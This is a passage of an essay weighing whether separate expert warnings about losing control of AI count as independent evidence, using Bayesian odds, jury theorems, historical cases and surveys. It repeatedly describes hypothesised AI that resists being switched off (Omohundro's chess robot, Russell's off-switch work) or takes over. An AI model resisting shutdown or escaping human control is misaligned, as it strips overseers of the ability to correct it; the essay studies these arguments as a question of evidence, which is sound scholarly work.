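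The two men made their announcements close together partly because they were reacting to the same systems. That does not in itself count against their independence, but it means the timing is not a second coincidence that needs explaining. They had also been colleagues for decades and could have discussed the matter at any point, and their public statements cannot settle whether they did.

Money is an unlikely explanation for Hinton's view, since Google was paying him until he resigned, and he said he left to speak freely. Shared venues are easier to find than a financial motive. Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni all signed Russell's open letter of 2015, although its wording was mild enough for people who did not fear losing control of AI. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories of a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.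 A year later they and Russell co-wrote a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Documents like these record an agreement that already existed, so counting them in addition to the individual signatories would count the same evidence twice.

### Experts who read the argument and then checked it

Bengio, Hinton and Russell in his later work are hard to classify for the same reason. Each knew the argument and then examined it with expertise that most of its originators lacked. Whether that makes them partly independent depends on the purpose of testing for independence.

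The case for yes is that a competent reader could have found a mistake. In 1993 the mathematician Nick Katz, checking Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, found a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. Katz did not discover the proof, but his approval of the repaired version would have been valuable because he had shown that he could withhold it. Shulman's objection to Omohundro's self-switching machine is a smaller example from this field. Shulman was not an outsider, but the objection was sound enough to change the plans of someone who had worked on the problem for longer.

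The case for saying no is that readers get the question and the examples from the same source as the conclusion, so they may all miss the same hidden assumption. Katz could check each line of a proof, but nobody in 2023 could examine a machine much more capable than people. Unlike with discoverers, the public also hears mostly about the readers who were persuaded, since a famous researcher who reads Bostrom and is unconvinced rarely makes the news.

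Both answers are right about different component claims. Hinton has spent his career on how machines learn, so his judgment that they may soon surpass people is partly independent, since it draws on knowledge he did not get from Bostrom. His reason for doubting that people could control such machines is a general comparison that requires no knowledge of neural networks, so his authority adds little to it. Bengio is also partly independent, because he rebuilt the argument step by step but took most of its parts from others. Russell's work on the off switch is the strongest check of the three because it produced a new result about control itself. None of the three should count as another discoverer of the AI control concern.

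The table grades each case on origin and checking separately, with "unknown" used as before.

| Case | Earliest known exposure | Origin of the worry | Checking | Money and venues | Find that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Asimov's stories | Independent of the Extropians with fairly high confidence, but not of science fiction; covers unwanted side effects only | Real, with a formal method | Ordinary research funds, mainstream conference | A draft or letter that mentions Vinge or the Extropians |
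| Omohundro, 2007–2008 | Good and Yudkowsky, by September 2007 | Unknown, transmission likely; the derivation from economics is probably his own | Real, with an explicit argument | Own company; Singularity Institute and Foresight events | A dated draft from before he knew of Yudkowsky's work |
| Russell, 1994 | Fiction, including Lodge's novel | Probably independent of the Extropians, but a question more than a warning | Little at this stage | No safety funding | Notes for the first edition that name a source |
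| Russell, 2014–2019 | Good and Vinge by 2003, Yudkowsky and Omohundro by 2009 | Transmission, added to his own earlier question | Strong, with new results on the off switch | Large grants came after the view | Private notes with the full argument from before 2003 |
| Bengio, 2023 | *Human Compatible*, by 2019 | Transmission | Real, mostly a reconstruction with a new remedy | Open Philanthropy grant in 2017, before his public alarm | Early notes with the worry in them |
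| Hinton, 2023 | Bostrom in person, by 2015 | Unknown for control; his own reasons for expecting machines to surpass people | Strong on machines surpassing people, thin on control | Left Google to speak; joint statements came later | Letters or lectures from before 2015 that raise loss of control |

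## How far independent agreement raises the probability of a claim

Most of the people in the last two sections were influenced by others in forming the AI control concern but also used their own judgment, so they are only partly independent. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, can combine evidence from such people to show how much their agreement raises the probability that the concern is correct. The arithmetic is easiest with odds.

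### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of being true has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on these odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert who considers whether machines might resist being switched off has a 0.3 chance of publishing a warning if the danger is real and a 0.1 chance if it is not. One warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the probability of danger was 10 per cent before the warning, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25 per cent.

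How far independent warnings raise the odds that a danger is real depends heavily on their likelihood ratio, which is how much more often people warn of real dangers than of imaginary ones. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the values used here are invented. If people would tell stories of rebellious creations whatever machines were like, the ratio is 1, and any number of such warnings leaves the odds unchanged. Four independent warnings multiply the odds by about 5 if each has a ratio of 1.5, and by 81 if each has a ratio of 3. Two people who agree about the whole history of the idea can therefore differ by a factor of about 16 in how much they think it raises the odds.

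The calculation also has to be done separately for each component claim, because a warning about badly chosen goals does not count as agreement with a claim about sudden self-improvement.

### Four witnesses

If four independent witnesses each multiply the odds of a claim by 3, together they multiply them by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). This would raise a probability of 10 per cent to 90 per cent, and one of 1 per cent to 45 per cent. If all four witnesses repeat one source, the factor is only 3, and the same probabilities would rise to 25 and 3 per cent.

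Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the witnesses are conditionally independent. This means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one person's view gives no information about another's. If X and Y are two people's warnings and H is the claim, the condition is:

P(X and Y, if H is true) = P(X, if H is true) × P(Y, if H is true)

The same must hold if H is false.

Independence should be assessed with the truth held fixed. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each get five out of six logic questions right. They will agree on at least two-thirds of the questions without cheating, because both are good at logic. If their mistakes are independent, Chad's agreement raises the probability that Beth's answer is right from 83 to 96 per cent. If they share a teacher who explains some topics badly, they will tend to get the same questions wrong, so their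 agreement raises that probability by less, even though neither has looked at the other's paper.

Usually nobody knows whether the early authors shared a source. Given that uncertainty, the likelihood ratio is much closer to 3, the value for a single shared source, than to 81, the value for four independent warnings. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all four repeat a single source and an 80 per cent chance that they are independent. The probability of four warnings is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or 0.0665, if the claim is true, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0201, if it is false, which gives a ratio of 3.3.

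| Chance that all four repeat one source | Factor by which four warnings multiply the odds |
|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 81 |
| 1 per cent | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 4.5 |
| 20 per cent | 3.3 |
| 100 per cent | 3 |

The factor falls so fast because four people would independently give the warning less than 1 per cent of the time, even if the claim were true. When all four do warn, a common source is therefore the likelier explanation. This is why good evidence of independence, such as dated private notes, is so valuable.

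The table assumes that someone picked the four people before knowing their views. But historians pick them because they gave warnings, which changes the calculation, as the discussion of silent experts below shows.

### The effective number of witnesses

Statisticians have a simpler way of allowing for dependence, which is to ask how many fully independent people a group is equivalent to. For n people, this effective number is:

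n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two people's views, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. For witnesses, one should measure r with the truth of the claim held fixed, since otherwise two people who are both good at finding the truth would look dependent.

Four witnesses with a correlation of r = 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2, independent witnesses. If each independent witness multiplies the odds by 3, the group multiplies them by about 3.6. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve problems reliably, gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent members.

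Applying the formula to testimony is a heuristic, because the derivation in *Odds Law* matches how widely a group's share of votes varies, not how strongly the group's agreement supports a claim. In the example of the possible common source, a 20 per cent chance that everyone repeats one source makes the correlation exactly 0.2. The formula then gives 2.5 effective witnesses and a factor of about 16, but the correct factor is 3.3. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula's factor of 3.6 roughly agrees with the correct factor of 3.0.

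A single correlation also may not show who depends on whom. In a common model of voting, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates this model into standard measures of correlation. In a simple version, each follower copies the leader 80 per cent of the time and otherwise makes an equally reliable judgement alone. The correlation is then 0.8 between the leader and a follower but only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, between two followers, so no single value of r describes the whole group. The effective number is still useful for showing roughly how quickly additional witnesses stop mattering, but it is not accurate to decimal places.

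### The experts who said nothing

So far the calculation has left out everyone who considered the danger and did not warn. Suppose that 20 experts considered it and only four warned. Each of the other 16 had a 0.7 chance of staying silent if the claim is true and a 0.9 chance if it is false. One expert's silence therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. That is weak evidence, but there are 16 such experts:

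3⁴ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁶ = 81 × 0.018 ≈ 1.5

Once the 16 silent experts are counted, the four warnings multiply the odds by about 1.5 instead of 81, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to 14 per cent. The factor is close to 1 because four is halfway between the six warnings expected among 20 experts if the claim were true and the two expected if it were false. Five warnings would multiply the odds by 5.6, but three would multiply them by 0.38, so the warnings and silences together would count against the claim.

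| Experts who considered the question | Warned | Silent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 81 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 63 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 26 | 0.12 |

The convergence argument's fourth premise is that the people counted fairly represent those who considered the question. This premise can matter as much as independence, because the same four warnings can be strong evidence for or against a claim, depending on how many people thought about the question and kept quiet. Nobody knows how many people did so in the first decades of computing.

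Many people who kept quiet had probably never considered the question, so their silence is not evidence either way. Suppose each of the 20 had a one in ten chance of thinking about it. The chance that any one of them warns then falls to 0.03 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. A warning still has a likelihood ratio of 3, but one person's silence now has a ratio of 0.97/0.99, which is close to 1. The overall factor is about 58. The result is the same if everyone thought about the question but only one in ten would have published anything on it, whatever they concluded.

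The second possibility is realistic. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that the vast majority of early AI publications give no view on how fast the field would progress towards human-level AI. Muehlhauser thought that most early AI scientists might have been sceptical of rapid progress but less motivated than the optimists to write about it. The same could be true of scepticism about danger.

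Open disagreement is much stronger evidence against a claim than silence. If an expert is three times as likely to dismiss a danger in print when it is imaginary as when it is real, one dismissal cancels one equally strong warning. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a distant prospect, if it would ever happen. A list of warnings alone would omit Shannon, just as it would omit someone who had never thought about the question.

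### Juries and common causes

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and all have the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, approaching certainty. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

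The jury theorem offers little direct support to the convergence argument, because no one has shown that the people who warned about machines were a majority of those who considered the matter. Its assumption of independence is also hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily independent just because voters do not influence one another, since shared evidence, concepts and methods can also push them all in the same direction.

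*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) examines the effects of such common causes. In one example, jurors feel more lenient when the sun shines. Even if they never speak to each other, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the weather is good and that the others will acquit too. Misleading evidence has a similar effect. If a pregnancy test gives a false negative, every doctor who relies on it is likely to make the same mistake.

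A problem is easy if the evidence and circumstances tend to lead people to the right answer, and hard if they tend to mislead. In one simple model, each person is as likely to be right about an easy problem as to be wrong about a hard one. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the problem is easy.

If 80 per cent of problems of a certain kind are easy, meaning that people are more likely to get them right than wrong, even an enormous group will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Its agreement can therefore multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 0.8/0.2, or 4. Consulting more people who have seen the same evidence cannot raise that limit, but a new kind of evidence could.

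The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma about treating people as independent. Holding fixed every influence they share, including the particular evidence that everyone saw, makes their independence more plausible. But their competence, meaning that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, becomes less plausible, because some of the possible cases will be misleading, and in those each person is more likely to be wrong.

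In the 1950s, people who worried about machines had seen the same few computers and heard the same public arguments about automation. In 2023, the experts who changed their minds were reacting to the same language models. If those models are a poor guide to later systems, they could have misled all the experts at once. Shared evidence could equally have misled the sceptics of any period, who had seen the same machines.

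### Followers and critical readers

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether it makes sense for a layperson to side with the larger number when experts disagree. His main example was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argued that their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

Goldman used Bayes' rule to show why. If X is the first person's belief in a claim H and Y is the second person's, the likelihood ratio for both together is the ratio for X multiplied by:

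P(Y, given X, if H is true) / P(Y, given X, if H is false)

A second person's agreement adds weight to a claim only if that person is more likely to accept the claim when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how much weight it adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1/1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who adopts 40 per cent of the guru's beliefs regardless of whether they are true, because 0.4/0.4 is also 1. A reader who would accept a true warning 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time has a ratio of 1.5.

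Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that even a believer who relies entirely on someone else can add weight to a claim. The believer must rely on the source critically, by assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the new belief with what they already know. Someone who just repeats the source adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to that person's irrationality, not to their dependence.

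*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's overview of the dispute, illustrates part of Lackey's case with two experts who separately read a new book in their field and accept its conclusion. The book is their only evidence for that conclusion, but each uses their own expertise to judge it. A layperson has more reason to believe the conclusion after hearing from both experts than after hearing from only one. Computer scientists who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* are in a similar position to these experts.

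Barnett accepts that critical readers add weight but argues that they do so because they are partly independent. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it first and catches half of her mistakes, without ever rejecting a correct answer. He is certain to agree if she is right and has a one-half chance of agreeing if she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. This raises the probability from 83 to 91 per cent, compared with 96 per cent if he had worked separately. If his checking never leads him to change an answer, his agreement adds no weight.

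Another of Lackey's cases is harder to classify. Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but first makes sure that she is good at logic. That seems to give an onlooker some more reason to trust her. Barnett replies that the reason comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth and not from his matching answer. If Chad had missed the exam, his opinion of her would have been equally good evidence. Likewise, a scientist who says that Bostrom is a careful thinker has given evidence about Bostrom, and adds little more by repeating his conclusion.

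In practice, Goldman and Lackey disagree less than it first seems. Goldman's fraction already gives weight to a reader who would have rejected a bad argument, whatever one calls that reader. So the weight of each expert who came to the AI control concern by reading depends on how likely that person was to reject the argument if it was wrong. A reader who was almost certain to be persuaded adds hardly any evidence, even if they spent months studying the argument.

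### Separate observations and separate reasoning

Dependence can arise without contact or borrowing. Barnett imagines that millions of people know a way of telling a chicken's sex by how it struts. The method is right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies it correctly. If one person judges a chicken to be male, the probability that it is male is 90 per cent. If millions make the same judgement, the probability is still 90 per cent, because anyone could have predicted that they would all give the same answer. This remains true even if each of them discovered the method alone.

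Historians test for independence by looking at contact, reading and dates. These tests can show that two people found the same argument separately, but not that they were unlikely to make the same mistake, which leaves a gap in the convergence argument. For example, two authors who had never heard of each other might both rely on the analogy that more intelligent beings usually dominate less intelligent ones, and both would be wrong if the analogy does not apply to machines.

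Separate observations are less likely to share an error. If several doctors each take a sample from a patient and run their own test for a virus, one faulty test need not affect the others, and each result adds evidence. The doctors can still share an error if all the test kits come from a bad batch, but they can reduce that risk by using kits from different batches.

Agreement among people who reason from the same premises mainly guards against errors in the reasoning. Mathematicians need that protection when they check a proof, but a forecast also depends on premises about the world, which checking the logic cannot confirm.

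Suppose four people separately examine whether a conclusion follows from certain premises, and each is right about such questions 80 per cent of the time. If the odds are even at first, one favourable verdict raises the probability that the conclusion follows to 80 per cent. Four independent favourable verdicts raise the odds to 4⁴, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6 per cent. But if the premises have only an even chance of being true, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 40 per cent after one verdict and just under 50 per cent after four, and further verdicts cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

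Most of the early warnings about machines were reasoned from premises, since nobody could observe a machine more capable than people. Omohundro, for example, argued that an AI such as a chess robot would resist being switched off. Others can confirm that this follows from his premises, but their agreement does not show that real systems will behave this way. The claim that a machine may fulfil its goal in unwanted ways is different, because people can observe this in ordinary programs.

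People who reason from different premises protect better against error than people who share them. *The Value of Independence between Experts* argues that experts who bring a wide range of critical viewpoints to a hypothesis are less likely to accept it in error. It also points out that experts can think for themselves without their judgments being statistically independent. Two engineers with the same training may both think for themselves and still overlook the same problem.

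In unusual cases, agreement between people who influence each other can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. Barnett describes a version of Beth and Chad who look for chances to disagree. Each is still right five times out of six, but they are never wrong together, so whenever they agree, they are right. Real people don't disagree this reliably, but people with complementary skills come closer. A philosopher and a computer engineer tend to make different mistakes, so a claim that withstands objections from both has been tested more thoroughly than one that two philosophers accept.

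### Clusters in a collection of forecasts

The 2016 study by Muehlhauser gives a good example of how a long list can shrink on inspection. It examined 65 published forecasts of when AI would match human abilities. These were forecasts of timing and not warnings, but lists of warnings can have the same problem. About 70 per cent of the forecasts came from three groups:

- Five were from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
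- Eighteen were from a close-knit circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s. Its members either used mailing lists such as the Extropians' and SL4 or were regularly in touch with people who did.
- Twenty-three were from people whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The groups differ in how closely their members were connected. The futurists had discussed these subjects with one another for years. Kruel's interviewees were more like respondents to a small survey. They included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and a historian, and they form a group mainly because Kruel asked them much the same questions at about the same time.

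Guessing the correlations gives a rough idea of the effect. If r is 0.5 among the early scientists and among the futurists, the groups count as about 1.7 and 1.9 independent people. If r is 0.1 among Kruel's interviewees, they count as about 7. Even if the remaining 19 forecasters were fully independent, all 65 would count as only about 30. The 18 futurists make up more than a quarter of the list but would contribute about 6 per cent of that total.

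The search for forecasts may have made the clustering worse. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the original collection, most of Kruel's interviews had appeared on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. Muehlhauser thought searchers with different contacts, for example in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

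## Agreement that does not come from truth

Even if the warnings were independent, the convergence argument would still need its third and fourth premises, which are that people were more likely to warn of the danger if it is real, and that the people counted fairly represent everyone who considered the danger. There are at least four reasons to doubt these premises: separate people can make the same mistake, an idea can be so easy to have that its recurrence means little, stories and habits of mind can suggest the idea, and historians may remember mainly the people who gave warnings.

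### The same mistake twice

Merton accepted that people sometimes reach errors independently, but he did not pursue the subject. The chemist Jeffrey Seeman did so in 2018, proposing "multiple independent errors" as the counterpart of multiple discoveries. He described five types:

- Several researchers misinterpret experimental data or the results of a computation.
- Several misjudge the value of someone else's research.
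- Several wrongly expect to achieve a certain experimental result.
- Several ignore or leave out relevant earlier work.
- Several fail because nobody has yet thought of the concept they need.

Seeman also distinguished errors that follow directly from existing knowledge from errors that involve a leap beyond it.

Ferrocene, an orange iron compound, is a good example of the first type. Seeman and Cantrill (2016), in *Wrong but seminal*, use it to show how a mistaken interpretation can open a new field. Around 1950 Samuel Miller, John Tebboth and John Tremaine, at the British Oxygen Company in London, made the compound by accident while trying to produce amines with an iron catalyst. Thomas Kealy and Peter Pauson, at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh, also made it by accident, from different ingredients and while trying to make a different product. Both teams worked out that each molecule contained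 one iron atom and two rings of five carbon atoms, but they proposed the same wrong structure, in which the iron sat in a line between the two rings with a single bond to each.

The two teams were in touch before either paper appeared. According to Sutton, a historian of science, Pauson saw the title of the London team's forthcoming paper in late 1951 and wrote to say that he too thought the molecule was probably linear. But *The classic sandwich* (Patel, 2024) dates the teams' submissions to July and August 1951, so each team had probably made the mistake before Pauson wrote.

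Their guess was reasonable, because chemists knew of many compounds with a single bond between a metal and carbon. But a rule published in 1927 could have given them reason to doubt it. Under this rule, stable compounds of metals like iron tend to have 18 outer electrons around the metal atom. Iron supplies 8, and two single bonds would add only 2 more. The textbook *Organometallic Chemistry* notes this shortfall and says that Pauson had repeated a mistake Franz Hein made 32 years earlier.

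Ernst Fischer in Munich and Robert Woodward and Geoffrey Wilkinson at Harvard distrusted the linear structure as soon as they read about it. They proposed that the iron sits between two parallel rings and bonds with all ten carbon atoms. Each ring then contributes 5 electrons, which with the iron's 8 makes 18. Pauson (1977), in *Aromatic Transition Metal Complexes the First 25 Years*, wrote that the three men reached this structure independently, and that another chemist had suggested it to him even earlier. Jack Dunitz and Leslie Orgel at Oxford were sceptical and tested the proposal with X-rays in 1952. Dunitz recalled in an account published by Oregon State University, "Extraordinary as it seemed to me, the Harvard proposal was correct."

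Chemists working separately therefore agreed first on the wrong structure and later on the right one, and X-rays settled which was correct. In the autumn of 1951, two published or submitted opinions favored the wrong structure and none favored the right one.

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that such coincidences should be rare, because there are usually many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. This reply works well for a question with many possible answers, such as where in the sky to look for a planet. It works less well when there are only two possible answers, or when one wrong answer is especially tempting. Whether people will be able to control very capable machines is a question with both features. The tempting answer comes from the analogy with more intelligent beings dominating less intelligent ones. Sceptics can share an error too, such as assuming that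 a program cannot surprise the person who wrote it.

One way to test for a shared error is to identify the assumption behind it and check whether people who don't make that assumption still reach the same conclusion. Hinton's reason for doubting human control depends on the analogy, but Wiener's argument from the speed of machines and Omohundro's from the chess robot's goal do not. Those two arguments make it less likely that the fourth component claim, that switching a machine off or restraining it may fail, rests entirely on one bad analogy.

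### An idea that was easy to have

An invention can be patented in America only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. When several people make the same invention at about the same time, a court may infer that it was obvious, and Lemley mentions in passing that this sometimes counts against a patent. In 2010 the Federal Circuit, the American appeal court for patent cases, applied this reasoning to a machine that breaks apart bundles of corrugated board. In a passage quoted by the law firm Foley, the court called independent inventions within a short time persuasive evidence that the machine was "the product only of ordinary mechanical or engineering skill".

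Vermont (2007) explains in *The Angel is in the Big Picture* that courts already treat the failure of others as a sign that an invention was not obvious, so for consistency they should treat the success of others as a sign that it was obvious. But Vermont could not see how courts would decide how much weight to give this evidence.

The same reasoning poses a problem for the convergence argument. The more people who thought of machines taking over, the easier the thought must have been, and an easy thought may occur to people whether or not it is true. Suppose that someone who considers the question has a 90 per cent chance of voicing the worry if it is sound and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. Each warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Four independent warnings would multiply the odds that the worry is sound by about 1.6, which would raise a 10 per cent probability to about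 15 per cent.

But the worry's obviousness is not evidence against it. An obvious invention works as well as a brilliant one, and courts deny it a patent only because its inventor does not need the reward.

The best reply to the obviousness explanation comes from a later case about CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing genes. In 2012 a team that included University of California researchers showed that the tool could cut DNA in a test tube. Six research groups then made it work in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have, according to Gibbons Law Alert's *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Finding That CRISPR-Cas9 Inventions Are Patentably Distinct*. The university argued that so many quick successes showed this step was obvious, which should defeat the patent claims of one of the groups, at the Broad Institute. The Federal Circuit disagreed in 2018. Midpage's *University of California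 v. Broad* explains that the patent board could treat the simultaneous work as evidence that researchers had a motive to try, but not as proof that they expected to succeed. They had good reasons for doubt, since earlier attempts with other systems had failed and the university's own inventors had expressed uncertainty. IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* (2019) contrasts the two cases to show that simultaneous invention does not by itself settle whether an invention was obvious.

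The court's distinction is useful here because an obvious question can have a difficult answer. Anyone who thought seriously about intelligent machines had reason to ask whether people could control them. That explains why so many people asked, but not why some of them, after working on the question, concluded that the danger was real.

If obviousness explains the convergence, people should mostly agree on the easy parts of the concern and raise similar fears about technologies that turn out to be harmless. If the concern is sound, unconnected people should also reach the harder parts. The evidence so far is mixed. The bare idea of machines taking over recurs far more often than any detailed argument for it. But the third claim, that a machine may fulfil its goal in unwanted ways, looks less obvious by the patent courts' standard, since Butler, Turing and Good all wrote about powerful machines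 without arguing for it. Weld and Etzioni reached that claim from the problem of deleted files, which is therefore more informative than another prediction of machine rule.

### Stories and the habit of seeing persons

The golem has many successors in fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature takes revenge on the scientist who abandoned it. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill every human but one. People who have never met can give similar warnings because they know these same stories. Butler also influenced Turing and Wiener directly.

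Some of the early writers openly drew on such stories. Wiener called his last book on the subject *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). Good remarked in 1965 that the need for an ultraintelligent machine to be docile was seldom mentioned outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Both men clearly had fiction in mind when they wrote about the worry, though they may not have got it from there.

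People tend to see intentions in objects, including computers, and this habit could have the same effect without any story. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people who chased, fought or hid from one another. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was only a program, but she still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

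If this is where the warnings come from, the machines in them should have human motives such as resentment, pride or a wish to be free. Some do, such as Posner's disobedient machines, which would fit well in *R.U.R.* But Wiener's bottle factory and Weld and Etzioni's softbot have no such motives and do harm by carrying out their orders. Omohundro's argument doesn't need human motives either, although he compares the chess robot to a sociopath.

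The tendency to see machines as persons could produce false reassurance as easily as false alarm, although frightening stories are probably more memorable than comforting ones. Someone who imagines a machine as a sensible employee will expect it to understand what they really meant, which is the mistake Wiener warned about. Butler gave his machines human virtues and concluded that they would treat people kindly.

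One test is to rewrite each argument without words such as "want", "obey" and "rebel", and see whether it still holds. Most of Omohundro's argument remains, because it can be restated as a claim about which actions win the most chess games, but nothing is left of a warning that machines will tire of serving people. Historians could also compare warnings from people who grew up with different stories. Fiction is the likelier source if the warnings follow the plots of local stories, and a less likely one if people with different stories describe the same mechanism.

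### The people who disagreed or said nothing

About four months after Wiener's 1960 article, the same journal published a reply by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation: A Refutation*. Samuel was unusually well placed to object, because Wiener had used programs that learned to play checkers as evidence and Samuel had written the best-known one.

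Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by the programmer's rules. A program can modify other programs, but a person still has to specify how. Samuel saw an unbridgeable gap between a machine that carries out human wishes, however elaborate, and one with a will of its own. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic is real or that human will is an illusion.

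This objection is strong against stories of rebellion but weak against Wiener's main argument. Wiener feared exactly the kind of machine that does only what people put into it, because people may put in the wrong instruction. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions could also include those of Omohundro's chess robot, which serve only its original goal. Any fair count of expert opinion should still include Samuel, along with Shannon.

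People disagree about whether most other AI pioneers were worried. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that for the most part they gave no serious thought to safety. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, supports him, since it lists self-improvement as a research topic but mentions no danger. One explanation is that the pioneers privately thought such machines were a long way off. But in 1965 Herbert Simon publicly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Another explanation is that the danger is hard to see until someone has worked out the argument. A third is that the pioneers were no less worried than later researchers, but the field was so small that the same share of attention would have produced only a handful of publications.

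The best evidence comes from a poll by Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI about the field's prospects. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Michie reported that about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

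Michie's results suggest that many researchers who published nothing on the subject would have admitted some concern if asked, but they also show that about half would not have. He polled only people he could reach, and ticking a box takes less thought than writing an article. But the poll has a great advantage over any list of famous warnings, because it also counted the people who were not concerned.

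Modern surveys are larger but give very different impressions depending on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers surveyed in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer when asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3 per cent named existential risks and 4 per cent named alignment and control, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. In response to a separate question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

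A 2023 survey instead asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and point out that it came from an organisation focused on existential risk. Their own question counts only a person's greatest worry, and someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Only about 5 per cent of the researchers they invited completed the survey, and AI has advanced a lot since 2024. The 3 per cent figure is good evidence that few researchers then made extinction their main concern, but poor evidence of how many thought it possible.

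Defenders of the convergence argument can fairly say that selection hides worried people as well as sceptics, since people may keep an unfashionable worry to themselves to avoid ridicule. A historian could address this by choosing people before looking at their opinions, for example by taking everyone who attended the Dartmouth workshop, or every member of the Ratio Club, and searching their papers for any view on the subject. A good share of those who examined the concern should have accepted it if it is sound and was reasonably easy to assess, but only a small share if selection explains the apparent convergence. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are a tiny sample of this kind, and they split two to one in favour of the concern.

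### Three earlier warnings

The three famous warnings below offer a rough check on how much independence matters, though three such cases cannot show how often warnings come true. The authors did not work in full isolation from one another in any of these cases, but they differed greatly in how much each checked the claim for himself.

The first is the forecast of mass famine. William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that the United States would soon have to choose which countries to feed, and put India among those beyond saving. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had read the Paddocks' book, praised it highly and supported their plan for rationing food aid. All three were also reacting to India's failed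 monsoons of 1965 and 1966, and drawing on an argument about population and food that goes back to Malthus.

Ehrlich's agreement therefore added little to the Paddocks' forecast, and the forecast was wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. The two books' warnings did not prompt India to adopt these varieties, since it had imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, before either book appeared. Ehrlich and the Paddocks all wrongly assumed that harvests could not grow quickly enough, though results from the new varieties could have given them reason to doubt it.

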